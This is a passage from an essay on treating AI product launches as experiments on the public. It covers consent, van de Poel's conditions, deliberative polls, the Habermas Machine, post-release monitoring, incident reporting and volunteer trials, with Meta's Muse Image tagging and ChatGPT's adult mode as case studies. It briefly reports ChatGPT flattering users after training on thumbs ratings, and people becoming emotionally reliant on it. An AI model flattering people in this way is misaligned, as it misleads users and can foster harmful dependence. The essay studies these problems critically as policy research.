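But cities do sometimes experiment with drinking water. In January 1945 Grand Rapids, Michigan, began adding fluoride to its supply to test whether this would reduce tooth decay in children, with nearby Muskegon as the comparison. The city did not get each resident's consent, but its elected commission had approved the plan, and researchers had already studied towns whose water naturally contained fluoride. People still argue about fluoridation, and some think a majority has no right to medicate a minority. Even so, the residents of Grand Rapids had a say through their representatives, which ChatGPT's first users and the people around them did not.

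Consent has another weakness when a technology is new, because nobody can describe unforeseen effects to the people being asked to accept them. Martin and Schinzinger tried to solve both problems by letting a group with similar interests and exposure to risk consent on behalf of individuals, once the information a rational person would need was widely available. SAG-AFTRA could perhaps have done this for actors, but it is harder to think of a group that could do it for people in the background of holiday photos. Van de Poel points out that Martin and Schinzinger do not say whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, any member has a veto again, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful that the result is still informed consent.

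### Sixteen conditions in place of one signature

Van de Poel proposes identifying what informed consent is supposed to protect and finding other ways to protect it. He reviewed three sets of rules for research on people: the Nuremberg Code (which followed the trials of Nazi doctors), the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, and part of the Common Rule. He sorted their requirements under four principles from medical ethics, then adapted them to technologies whose risks are partly unknown, which gave him 16 conditions.

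| Principle | Conditions for an acceptable experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits<br>2. Monitoring of data and risks, with respect for privacy<br>3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop<br>4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible<br>5. Deliberate, gradual scaling up<br>6. Flexibility, without locking society into the technology<br>7. No weakening of society's resilience |
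| Doing good | 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefits<br>9. Clear responsibility for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. Subjects are informed<br>11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve<br>12. Subjects can influence the experiment<br>13. Subjects can withdraw |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people are left out, get extra protection or benefit particularly<br>15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits<br>16. Reversal of harm or, where impossible, compensation |

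An earlier version of his list, which Puschmann and Bozdag used to criticize online experiments, included informed consent. The 2015 version instead requires that people be informed and that a democratic body approve the experiment on their behalf. Because a majority could approve an experiment that sacrifices a few people, the remaining conditions give individuals some influence, a way to withdraw, and a claim to protection or compensation.

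Van de Poel intends each condition as an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, not as an item on a checklist, and he expects people to revise the list as they use it. A minor change, such as a new font, should not have to meet all 16. The conditions make most sense for unfamiliar features that could hurt someone, which describes Muse Image tagging fairly well. People had been editing photos of one another for decades, but not by typing a stranger's account name into a chatbot. The table applies the ten conditions that reveal most about the release.

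| Condition | Muse Image tagging | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No other way to learn | Meta could have surveyed account owners or begun with volunteers | Unmet |
| 2. Monitoring | Meta cited feedback but published no figures | Unknown |
| 3. Able and willing to stop | Meta removed the feature after three days | Met |
| 5. Gradual scaling up | Any adult's public account was available from the start | Unmet |
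| 10. Subjects informed | Meta announced the feature but did not notify people when someone tagged them | Unmet |
| 11. Democratic approval | Meta announced none | Unmet, as far as is known |
| 12. Influence | Objectors got the feature removed but had no known part in designing it | Partly met |
| 13. Withdrawal | Account owners had a switch, which some could not find; other bystanders had none | Partly met |
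| 14. Protection of the vulnerable | Minors' accounts were excluded; safeguards for adults facing harassment are unclear | Unknown |
| 16. Reversal or compensation | Opting out did not delete existing pictures; Meta announced no compensation | Unmet for pictures people had kept |

Meta did best on stopping, the one condition that the practice of releasing and withdrawing features is designed to meet. Most of its failures came before the launch, when they would have been easy to avoid. An opt-in trial with a few thousand volunteers would have informed the account owners, let them stay out and limited the number of unwanted pictures. It would not have helped someone without an account who appeared in a volunteer's photo, but Meta could have restricted the tool to the volunteer's own face.

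The likely harm to any one person from a tool that put people on party invitations was small, and three days is a short time. A defender of Meta could therefore say that these ethical demands are excessive. The small harm and short duration are good reasons not to require approval from a democratic body, which would be slow and expensive, but they don't justify skipping the opt-in, which costs little and which the actors' union had asked for.

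### Who would check?

These conditions do little to constrain a company that decides for itself whether it has met them. Taylor compares the situation with medicine, where abuses led to formal limits on what researchers may do. In one such abuse, the Tuskegee study, American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. She argues that generative AI has no comparable mechanism for considering harm before it happens. Instead, she writes, much current regulation makes individuals responsible for their own safety, even though they are the subjects of the experiment. She wants regulators to extend the definition of experimentation to digital and data-driven testing and to hold the companies accountable.

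Public reaction is currently the main check on many releases. Nathan Lambert, a researcher then at the AI company Hugging Face, told Mims in 2023 that he would rather have Microsoft run the experiment than a startup, because Microsoft would at least address problems "when the press cycle gets really bad". This check protects people whose complaints interest the press. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, observed in the same article that new drugs and new forms of transport have to meet standards before they reach the public, and that AI had no such standards.

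The Zurich case suggests that a committee alone may not be enough, because researchers can ignore advice that does not bind them. Meyer's findings suggest that if regulators imposed checks only on what companies call experiments, companies could avoid them by measuring less or keeping quiet about what they measure. Meyer and colleagues warn that policymakers who expect objections may skip a test or run it in secret. A regulator would do better to base these checks on how a feature could affect people, especially those who have not chosen to use it, whatever the company hopes to learn.

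A consent rule would still have to specify who can approve the riskier releases on the public's behalf. A legislature can't vote on every new Instagram feature, and an ethics committee has no mandate from the people affected. A panel of randomly chosen citizens might be a better choice, provided it met before the launch and the company had to take its answer seriously.

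## Asking people before release: deliberative polls and citizen panels

Governments sometimes convene citizens' assemblies, whose randomly chosen members usually meet over several weekends and write recommendations. A deliberative poll is quicker and ends in a survey, so it suits a company that wants numbers. The organizers survey a random sample of people, let them study and discuss the question, and then survey them again. James Fishkin, a political scientist who now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, proposed the method in 1988. Organizers have used it more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to the lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*.

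Fishkin argued that ordinary polls mostly pick up impressions of headlines, because people have little reason to study a question when their own answer will hardly affect the outcome. He wanted to measure considered opinion, meaning what people think after they have received balanced information and discussed the question. Meta has worked with his laboratory on several deliberative polls about AI since 2023, but it still released Muse Image tagging with an opt-out default.

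### How a deliberative poll works

Meta's forum on chatbots took place over a weekend in October 2023, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) explains how the organizers ran it.

The organizers began with a sample of the whole public, because people who complain about a product differ from people who don't. In the United States, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,082 people, of whom 1,357 were interested in joining the discussions. The organizers invited 968 of these, and 393 took part.

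The sample was less random than the method requires. YouGov recruits from a panel of people who signed up to answer surveys, and fewer than one in ten of those it interviewed ended up deliberating. Almost 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while a Pew survey four months later found that only 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The two questions differ slightly, but people curious about AI were almost certainly overrepresented, and weighting the results by age, gender and education would not fully correct for that. Still, participants were not selected for being angry, so the sample avoided that source of bias.

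Participants first rated proposals from 0 to 10 in a survey, which recorded their views while they knew about as little as everyone else. They then received briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, since many people have heard only one side of an issue or nothing at all. A committee of advisers had checked the materials.

Next, the participants discussed the proposals in small groups by video. Stanford uses a software moderator to keep confident speakers from taking over. It manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who have said nothing and intervenes when someone is uncivil. Each group also agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, so participants could ask about anything the briefing had left out.

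After the event, participants answered the same survey again, as did a control group of about 240 Americans who had also been interested but were not invited. Without a control group, the organizers could mistake the effect of the news for the effect of the discussions.

One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service, even without telling them. Participants' average rating of it fell by 0.96, from 5.11 to 4.15, while the control group's fell by 0.37, from 5.14 to 4.77. So the event itself accounts for a drop of about 0.6. Before the event, 44% of the American participants favored the proposal and 36% opposed it. Afterwards, 34% favored it and 52% opposed it. A company that relied on the first survey would have concluded that more people favored the proposal than opposed it.

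Most opinions moved much less. Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control group on 36 proposals, and in the United States the difference was statistically significant for only four, about two of which would be expected by chance. In Spain it was significant for 11. The Stanford researchers reply that an opinion is worth more once people have heard the arguments against it, even if it doesn't change. That is reasonable, but an ordinary survey would have given Meta nearly the same American results with much less effort. However, nobody can tell beforehand which few answers will change.

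### What AI companies have asked

Meta's next AI forum, in October 2024, had 887 participants by Meta's count and was about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. One of its guiding questions was how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI have also run their own public exercises.

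| Exercise | Participants | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution (2023) | About 1,000 Americans | Rules for a chatbot, many of which they wrote |
| Meta's chatbot forum (October 2023) | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Proposals on how chatbots should behave |
| Meta's agents forum (October 2024) | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How agents should personalize and interact |
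| OpenAI's public input (2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Alternative chatbot answers |
| Meta's AI glasses forum (November 2025) | 319 Americans | What glasses should record, and who should decide |
| Industry-wide forum (November 2025) | 503 people in India and the US | How people should use AI agents |

The glasses forum produced some of the clearest shifts. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that opposition to glasses that constantly monitor the wearer's surroundings and automatically select what to record rose from 55% to 73%, while support fell only from 18% to 16%. Nearly all of the net increase in opposition came from a drop in the share of people who were in the middle or had no view. A backlash probably would not have included these people.

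At the same event, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 38% to 47%. This share has risen in all ten of the national samples that Meta and Stanford have surveyed since 2023. Despite these increases, the glasses forum seems unlikely to have been designed as advertising, because it also strengthened opposition to constant recording. However, a fifth of its participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group.

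A more serious doubt is how informed the participants were by the end. The share who could define a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact, rose from 38% to 55%. Only 13% could say what kind of data language models use, barely more than before. Even after a weekend of discussion, people's considered opinions about AI can rest on a poor understanding of how it works.

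Six companies took part in the industry-wide forum: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to risky uses if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted agents to ask about a user's culture rather than guess it from location or language. Neither account names a product that a company changed as a result. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the findings underscored the importance of areas the company was already focusing on. More companies were due to join a second forum in 2026.

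Anthropic's exercise had a more direct effect on a model, though it was not a deliberative poll, since participants received no briefing and held no discussions. The company trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's. The researchers kept rules that appealed to both of the main opinion groups, and about half of the ideas in them overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. They trained one small model on each set of principles. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than the other on a standard test and did equally well at language and mathematics.

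Anthropic later added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3. The change was small given that 1,000 people took part, but it is unusually easy to trace to their input.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public opinion with the Model Spec, the company's published guidelines for how its models should behave. Each participant saw at least five prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

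OpenAI clarified its rules on political content written for a broad audience, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). It rejected a popular proposal to allow political content tailored to particular people, because of the risk of mass targeting. It deferred another popular proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults.

### The Habermas Machine

These exercises mostly produce percentages, but a company that wants to fix a feature also needs to know what version people would accept. A team at Google DeepMind built a system that could help with this, the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *Science* in October 2024. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about reaching agreement through discussion.

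About five people each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if the members had voted. The members then write criticisms of the winning draft, which the system uses to produce a revised statement.

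In experiments, British participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, not professionals, so this doesn't show that the system can replace a skilled mediator. Groups also became less divided after the process, and the revised statements gave noticeable weight to the criticisms of members in the minority. The researchers then repeated the process with a sample of about 200 people that matched the British population.

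DeepMind has since released code for the system, and several of its creators have written an essay on whether AI mediation could let many more people deliberate with equal influence. If it can, a developer could put a plan like Muse Image tagging to hundreds of small groups and read each group's conditions for accepting it. But the system only generates statements meant to win people's endorsement. It does not brief participants or correct their mistakes, which Fishkin's experts can do. A company that used its own AI to summarize public objections to its AI would also need someone independent to check the summaries.

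### Would the public react the same way?

A deliberative poll estimates what people would think of a feature if they had studied it. Most people who hear about a launch never will, and their reactions can be milder or harsher than considered opinion. Meta therefore could not have learned from such a poll how angry people would be about tagging.

Before deliberating at the 2023 forum, more Americans favored than opposed letting chatbots use past conversations without informing people. A company that did this might have drawn few complaints at launch, even though most people would object once they had thought about it. A third of the Americans also wanted chatbots to remind people with every answer that they are not human, but only 19% did after deliberating. A company that followed this considered opinion and gave fewer reminders might therefore get more complaints.

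A developer that mainly wants to avoid backlash would do better to show its plans to the people likely to start it, such as a union or a group of open-source investigators. To find out whether a feature deserves to be accepted, it should prefer a deliberative poll, because participants have to consider reasons, including those of people unlike themselves. A well-informed majority can still be unfair to a minority.

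A panel also cannot anticipate everything. A few hundred citizens discussing Google Earth's image tool might never have thought to request a fake image of a bombed hospital, as Henk van Ess did. Their opinion would be more useful on a question of values that the company already understands, such as whether to ask permission before using someone's photos.

### Descriptions, agendas and promises

Defenders of early release would object that people need to experience a product before they can say what they will accept, and that forum participants judge only a description. This criticism could apply to the glasses forum, because few Americans own such glasses. When participants considered a future ten years away in which many people wear them, 83% wanted the wearer to control recording, compared with 86% for the present. Their view may be stable, or they may have found that future hard to imagine.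 The forum's report acknowledges that firsthand experience would help people understand what such devices can do.

But a company can let people try a product without releasing it. OpenAI's participants compared answers from a chatbot rather than descriptions of them. Meta could have lent its participants glasses for an afternoon, or shown them pictures that Muse Image had made from volunteers' accounts.

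The company's control over the agenda is harder to fix. Stanford relies on advisers to check the briefing materials, and the advisers for the industry-wide forum included the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. Participants can raise neglected points with the experts, but the second survey still contains only the questions the organizers wrote.

In the glasses forum, the proposals about recording all took the wearer's point of view, for example "I should control when AI is processing my environment". The survey's choices for who should decide how people use the glasses in public were individuals themselves, companies, governments, the AI assistant or no rules at all. No proposal gave a say to the person being recorded. Most participants presumably had no such glasses and so were far more likely to be bystanders than wearers, but in the survey they had to imagine being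 customers.

Participants brought up bystanders anyway. One said that constant recording would "disrespect other people that may not want to be captured", and many thought wearers should get consent before recording in shared private spaces. A product team that looked only at the percentages would miss these concerns. None of the published proposals concerned face recognition either, though Meta began adding code for it to the glasses' phone app two months later.

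An independent organizer can choose different questions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025 the lab asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about proposals in Colorado's AI law. These proposals came from a legislature rather than from a company with something to sell.

Companies can also ignore the answers. In *Insights from global conversations* (June 2023), OpenAI promised to keep investing in pilots of public input into its "deployment decisions". In its exercise two years later, OpenAI asked participants how a model should answer, not whether to release a product, and its internal reviewers decided which changes to adopt. OpenAI had good reason to keep that power, because participants had compared single answers and had not considered what would happen if millions of people used the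 same rule. But keeping it meant that nobody outside the company could insist on a change.

Deliberative polls have had more influence under outside scrutiny. Electric utilities in Texas held a series of them between 1996 and 1998, when state regulators required the utilities to consult their customers. Companies had therefore used the model before Meta did, although Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, told Democracy Technologies that Rose knew of none. In the Texas polls, the average share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, and the results helped persuade the utilities and the state to invest in wind power. In 2017 the South Korean government went further and promised in advance to follow a citizens' panel on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The panel voted to finish them, and the president kept the promise even though he had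 campaigned against nuclear power.

An AI company could make a similar promise about a narrow question, such as a default setting. It would have to publish beforehand which results would change its plans.

Without such a promise, a company can consult people just to look responsive. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of this "participation washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They argue that brief consultations often take people's knowledge without giving them a lasting share in decisions, while the company gains a reputation for listening. They want participation to be long-term and to give people real influence.

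*Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) gives Meta's main reply, which is that it publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them. This reply has some force, because a company that only wanted protection from criticism would be foolish to publish evidence that its customers dislike something it plans to do. Publication does not oblige Meta to act on the results, but it makes it harder for Meta to claim that it didn't know what people thought.

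### Is it too slow and expensive?

Developers can get feedback from a backlash within days and without paying to collect it, but a deliberative poll takes months to organize. Meta's glasses forum met in November 2025, and its report came out in June 2026.

Cost is less of a problem. According to EPFL's *Deliberative opinion poll*, Fishkin suggested in 2021 that organizers could cut costs by meeting online. Meta's forums meet online. Even if a forum still cost $1,000 for each of 400 participants, the total would be $400,000, roughly what Meta earned every minute in 2025. As the earlier arithmetic suggested, a survey can be worth more than a backlash even if it is often wrong.

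Delay matters more to a company that is racing competitors, and a forum's findings about a particular model may be out of date by the time they arrive. The Collective Intelligence Project wrote in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it joined the industry-wide forum partly because companies were already releasing agents, so "decisions are de facto being made".

But much of the delay comes from recruiting people, preparing materials and writing the report. A company could keep a panel ready, as polling firms do, and read the second survey the day it closes. It also does not need a new forum for every feature, because some questions stay much the same from one model to the next. One is whether people want to be asked before a company uses their personal material, which Meta had asked about in 2023.

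### What Meta already knew before Muse Image

Neither the 12 topics in the 2023 forum nor the published proposals from the glasses forum covered the use of a person's likeness. Meta could therefore truthfully say that participants never told it what they thought of tagging.

The 2023 survey asked whether chatbots should use information such as people's online activity to personalize their answers, then repeated the question with the words "with the permission of the user" added. The table shows support for each version after deliberation.

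| Country | Permission not mentioned | With permission |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 65% | 83% |
| Germany | 32% | 58% |
| Spain | 59% | 80% |
| United States | 43% | 71% |

Chang and colleagues concluded that participants didn't mind chatbots relying on user data, but wanted users "to allow such an option, not for it to exist by default," which is essentially an opt-in. Meta published this conclusion more than two years before it launched tagging with an opt-out.

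Meta could have learned this from an ordinary poll. In the first survey, before the American participants had seen the expert panels or discussed anything, mentioning permission raised their support by 21 points.

Another question in the same survey concerned non-users, specifically whether someone should be able to use a chatbot to help with a relationship without the other person knowing. The American control group rated this about 3.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.4 if the other person knew. Similarly, Meta's tagging tool did not tell people when someone used their photos.

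It would be surprising if people cared less about permission for tagging than for the use of their online activity, because they had less to gain from tagging. In the 2023 questions, most people wanted to be asked for permission even though they were being offered a more helpful chatbot, whereas the benefit of tagging went to a stranger. Meta could answer that online activity is private, while tagging used photos that people had chosen to show to everyone, so someone might reasonably want to control only the first.

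Perhaps nobody who designed Muse Image had read the forum's report. Meta is a large company, and the people who study public opinion may have little contact with those who choose default settings. If so, another forum would not help much unless someone had to check each new product against its findings before launch.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI dropped a controversial feature before release, after a process that began with public input. Participants in its 2025 exercise had supported letting ChatGPT write erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI had put off a decision. On October 14, 2025, Sam Altman announced that the company would allow erotica for age-verified adults. The same day, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of experts to advise the company on healthy uses of AI.

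All eight members of the council warned against the plan, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They thought erotica could make people unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find a way to access the erotica. One member, citing people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". At one point the company's software classified about 12% of underage users as adults. Around 100 million teenagers were using ChatGPT each week, so that error rate could have let in millions of them.

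OpenAI continued working on the feature despite the council's warning, but kept delaying its release. In late March 2026 it put the plan on hold indefinitely. The company told the Financial Times that it first wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

The advisers described the likely harm accurately enough for OpenAI to want to study it, and the company learned that its age checks were unreliable without any child having to use the feature. This makes it hard to maintain Altman's claim that he knows of nothing that works except release.

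However, the advisers probably did not stop the feature by themselves. Their council had no power to block a release, so it needed allies, as protesters do after a release. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. They saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to OpenAI's reputation. Engineers had also struggled to keep the model from describing illegal acts, and families were already suing the company over deaths they blamed on ChatGPT.

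The public and the experts had also given OpenAI opposite answers. When OpenAI published the results of its 2025 exercise, it noted that participants had judged erotica "without considering children's safety or emotional reliance", the two dangers the council later raised. OpenAI could have used a deliberative poll to present a random sample of people with the council's warnings and the case for treating adults as adults, then asked the question again. It has not announced one, so it still does not know whether people would want adult mode after hearing both.

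## Structured ways to collect objections after release

OpenAI's advisers predicted that erotica could make some people too attached to ChatGPT, but nobody could have known how many until people had used it for months. Defenders of early release are right that some reactions appear only in use, but a developer can learn about them before there is a backlash.

### Watching public posts for a change

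Dai and colleagues found that posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT had been growing more common on Reddit's r/ChatGPT forum for almost a year before the flattering update of April 2025 put the subject in the news. They also designed a method for noticing such changes as they happen, called PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation).

The software converts each post into numbers that represent its meaning. A neural network then finds 64 themes that recur across the posts, and a language model names them. One is "emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant". People choose which themes to track. Each day the software calculates the share of new posts that involve a tracked theme and tests whether that share has risen more than 5% above its earlier average. It also tests whether the 64 themes still describe the forum well, and finds new ones if they don't. When the researchers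 ran the software on over two years of past posts, it had to find new themes only three times.

Anyone who runs an ordinary test for a change every day will eventually get a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one. PuLSE limits this risk by treating monitoring as a betting game.

Imagine that the monitor starts with $1 and bets each day that the theme's share of posts will be above a set line:

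new money = old money × (1 + stake × (today's share − line))

The stake is a number between 0 and 1, chosen using only data from earlier days. If the theme has not really grown past the line, no choice of stakes will make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that $1 ever becomes $10 is then at most one in ten, so raising an alert at $10 keeps the risk of a false alarm to at most 10%, however long the monitoring goes on.

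This protection makes the method slow. Suppose the line is 2% of posts and the theme rises to 3% and stays there. The money grows by at most 1% a day and takes 232 days to reach $10. If the line were 0.1% and the theme rose to 0.2%, an alert would take more than six years. Allowing larger stakes would speed this up, but as designed, PuLSE is much better at detecting growth in common themes than in rare ones.

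Dai and colleagues ran the test as if they had started it in the spring of 2024. Tracking only the therapy theme, they would have received an alert on October 20, about five months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Tracking more themes makes a false alert more likely, so each theme has to pass a higher bar. With three themes, the alert would have come on October 29. With all 64, the money for a theme would have to reach $640 to trigger an alert, and the alert would have come in mid-December.

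The researchers note that this was months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the effect. OpenAI had already acknowledged the risk in a short section on emotional reliance in its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o. A year later Sam Altman said OpenAI had "been closely tracking" personal and mental health uses "for the past year or so". If so, an alert in October 2024 would have been more useful to the public than to OpenAI.

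The researchers also chose the therapy theme in hindsight. With 64 themes tracked, another candidate, "medical and psychological advice", would have triggered an alert only in the second half of May 2025, after OpenAI had rolled back the flattering update. The themes that the software found in March 2023 included one about therapy, but it represented later posts too poorly to trigger any alert. Tracking everything would avoid the need to guess, but would delay the alert by about two months. Someone would still have to recognize which alerts mattered. Posts expressing gratitude toward ChatGPT also grew enough to trigger an alert in October 2024, and a product team could easily have taken that as good news.

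Even an alert about therapy does not show that people object to it. About 20% of the posts that discussed therapy but not companionship were personal stories of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. An alert can therefore reveal a risky use while people are still happy with it, which is an advantage over watching for complaints. But the developer then has to investigate whether the use is harming them.

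PuLSE's results depend on who posts. Reddit users aren't representative of all ChatGPT users, so their posts can't show what share of ChatGPT users rely on it emotionally. Bystanders who don't use ChatGPT have little reason to join a forum about it. A few obsessive users do not dominate the forum, however. The posts came from 89,346 accounts, which averaged about 1.5 posts each, and only 32 accounts posted more than 50 times.

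### A place to file reports

OpenAI's staff don't have to read complaints posted on Reddit. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent channel where people can report bad experiences with a particular AI system. An administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. The administrator could be the developer, an organization that uses the system (such as a hospital), or an outsider such as a government agency or a nonprofit.

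Their main model is VAERS, the American system for reporting health problems after vaccination. One report of a heart problem proves little, since people also develop them without being vaccinated. Officials therefore look for problems that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, then investigate. Doctors first noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccination. Researchers later used VAERS reports to help show that the extra risk was mainly in younger men.

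Staff at a complaints desk can receive just as many reports and miss the pattern. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank involved, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from analyzing them together.

For a tool like Muse Image, a report might include the picture, what was wrong with it, the date, and whether the person reporting uses Instagram. The administrator could promise to investigate within five days if 20 unconnected people reported the same kind of problem in a week. Investigators would then contact some of those people and try to reproduce the problem.

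A thumbs-down button collects much less. It records that a user disliked an answer but not why, and nobody has to investigate when the complaints accumulate. OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings in training contributed to the flattery problem. The button usually sits beside the AI's output, where a bystander will never see it.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are the most common format for user feedback on generative AI. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. When companies gave users a list of possible problems to choose from, the list always covered quality, such as accuracy or tone, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. Some options, such as "overactive refusal", would confuse most people.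 Most of the products gave no indication of what would happen to the feedback.

Frik and colleagues, some of whom work at eBay, also asked 13 eBay users to imagine problems with the company's AI features and report them on a prototype form. Some users who were given a potentially harmful problem skipped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons at first and looked for a reporting option or customer support, because they thought the thumbs were just for voting. The group was small and included nobody under 36, but the confusion is easy to understand. The researchers recommend keeping the thumbs and adding a separate "Report a problem" option.

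Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a public reporting system for AI and know of none like it in mainstream use. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows what such a system might find. It studied doctors' comments from a hospital trial of software that listens to appointments and writes the medical notes. Doctors left 467 written comments across 50,123 appointments. Among the comments related to safety, the largest group (72) concerned medication errors, such as wrong drug names and doses. Even one careful report of such an error is valuable, because the hospital can check it against what the doctor prescribed.

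The comments were much less useful for judging how common the errors were. Of 470 doctors, 415 left none, and one doctor left 151. Sixty-seven comments about sleep medicine seem to come from a single specialist, so they are not evidence that the software was especially bad at sleep medicine. Many doctors may also have corrected mistakes without reporting them. Patients, whose records contained the mistakes, could not use the channel because it was inside the doctors' app.

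Reports can sometimes show which groups are harmed more often than average, even when they can't show how many people are harmed. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people the system affects. Suppose women are half of the people whose photos a tool uses but file 80% of the reports, or 1.6 times their share. Women might just be more likely to report harm. But if whoever runs the reporting system can assume that women file at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average person, then women must be harmed at least 1.6 ÷ 1.25 = 1.28 times as often as average.

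The researchers combined this comparison with a running test like the one in PuLSE. With only a fraction of the data, the combined method identified groups in vaccine reports and mortgage decisions that earlier studies had found were disproportionately harmed. But the method requires knowing the makeup of the affected population, which a bank can get from its list of loan applicants. Meta has no such list of the people in the background of its users' photos.

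### Trials with volunteers and a published limit

Monitoring and reporting begin after the public has encountered a feature. A developer could instead test the feature first with volunteers who know what is being tested, which would also satisfy several of van de Poel's conditions for an acceptable experiment.

Meta could have tested Muse Image tagging with a few thousand Instagram volunteers, telling them that other participants would be able to make pictures from their photos and letting them leave at any time. After a month, it could have surveyed the participants and a random sample of the public, including people without Instagram accounts. The public sample would have seen some of the pictures, with the volunteers' permission, and learned how the tool made them. Meta would have needed this second group because people who volunteer to test a picture tool probably like such tools more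 than most people do. It could also have asked those who declined the invitation why they did.

Before the trial, Meta would publish which results would make it withdraw or change the feature. For example, it might promise to abandon the opt-out default unless it could be reasonably sure that fewer than 30% of the public would object. With 400 answers, the margin of error is about four points, so Meta would keep the default only if no more than about 25% of the sample objected. Another rule could stop the trial immediately if someone used the tool to make a sexual picture of a participant, because that would be unacceptable however many people approved of the feature.

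The 30% limit is a value judgment, and critics could reasonably argue for a lower one. Publishing the limit before Meta knows the result at least lets them make that argument early, and makes it harder for Meta to call a 45% objection rate encouraging.

No AI company appears to have run a trial with all these parts. The closest example may be Tone Check, an AI tool developed by the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia. When a newcomer adds promotional or biased wording to an article, the tool suggests revising it. The foundation began testing it on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias in September 2025.

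Wikimedia Phabricator's *[MILESTONE] Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check*, a page on the public site where Wikimedia Foundation staff plan their work, lists possible results and what the team would do about each. The team would pause its plans to expand the tool if people were at least 20% less likely to finish an edit when Tone Check appeared, or if other editors undid more of the resulting edits within 48 hours. The second condition protects experienced editors, who never see the prompt but have to clean up after newcomers.

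According to Wikimedia Phabricator, staff also planned to ask experienced editors which concerns staff had to address before the trial could proceed. They planned to announce the trial's findings on the three Wikipedias a week before turning the tool on for newcomers there.

Tone Check still falls well short of the full design. The software assigned newcomers to the test, so they had not volunteered. The limits measured behavior, so a newcomer who resented the prompt but finished the edit counted as a success. The plan did not include a representative survey. The team also added early findings to the planning page while the trial was running, whereas a stricter version would have settled the whole plan before any data arrived. Wikimedia also has more reason than most companies to accept limits on itself, because it depends on volunteer editors who can stop working.

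### Comparison with a backlash

| | Backlash | Monitoring public posts | Individual reporting | Volunteer trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days if posts spread widely; otherwise months or never | About five months in the GPT-4o test | Depends on how many people know about the channel | Weeks or months, before general release |
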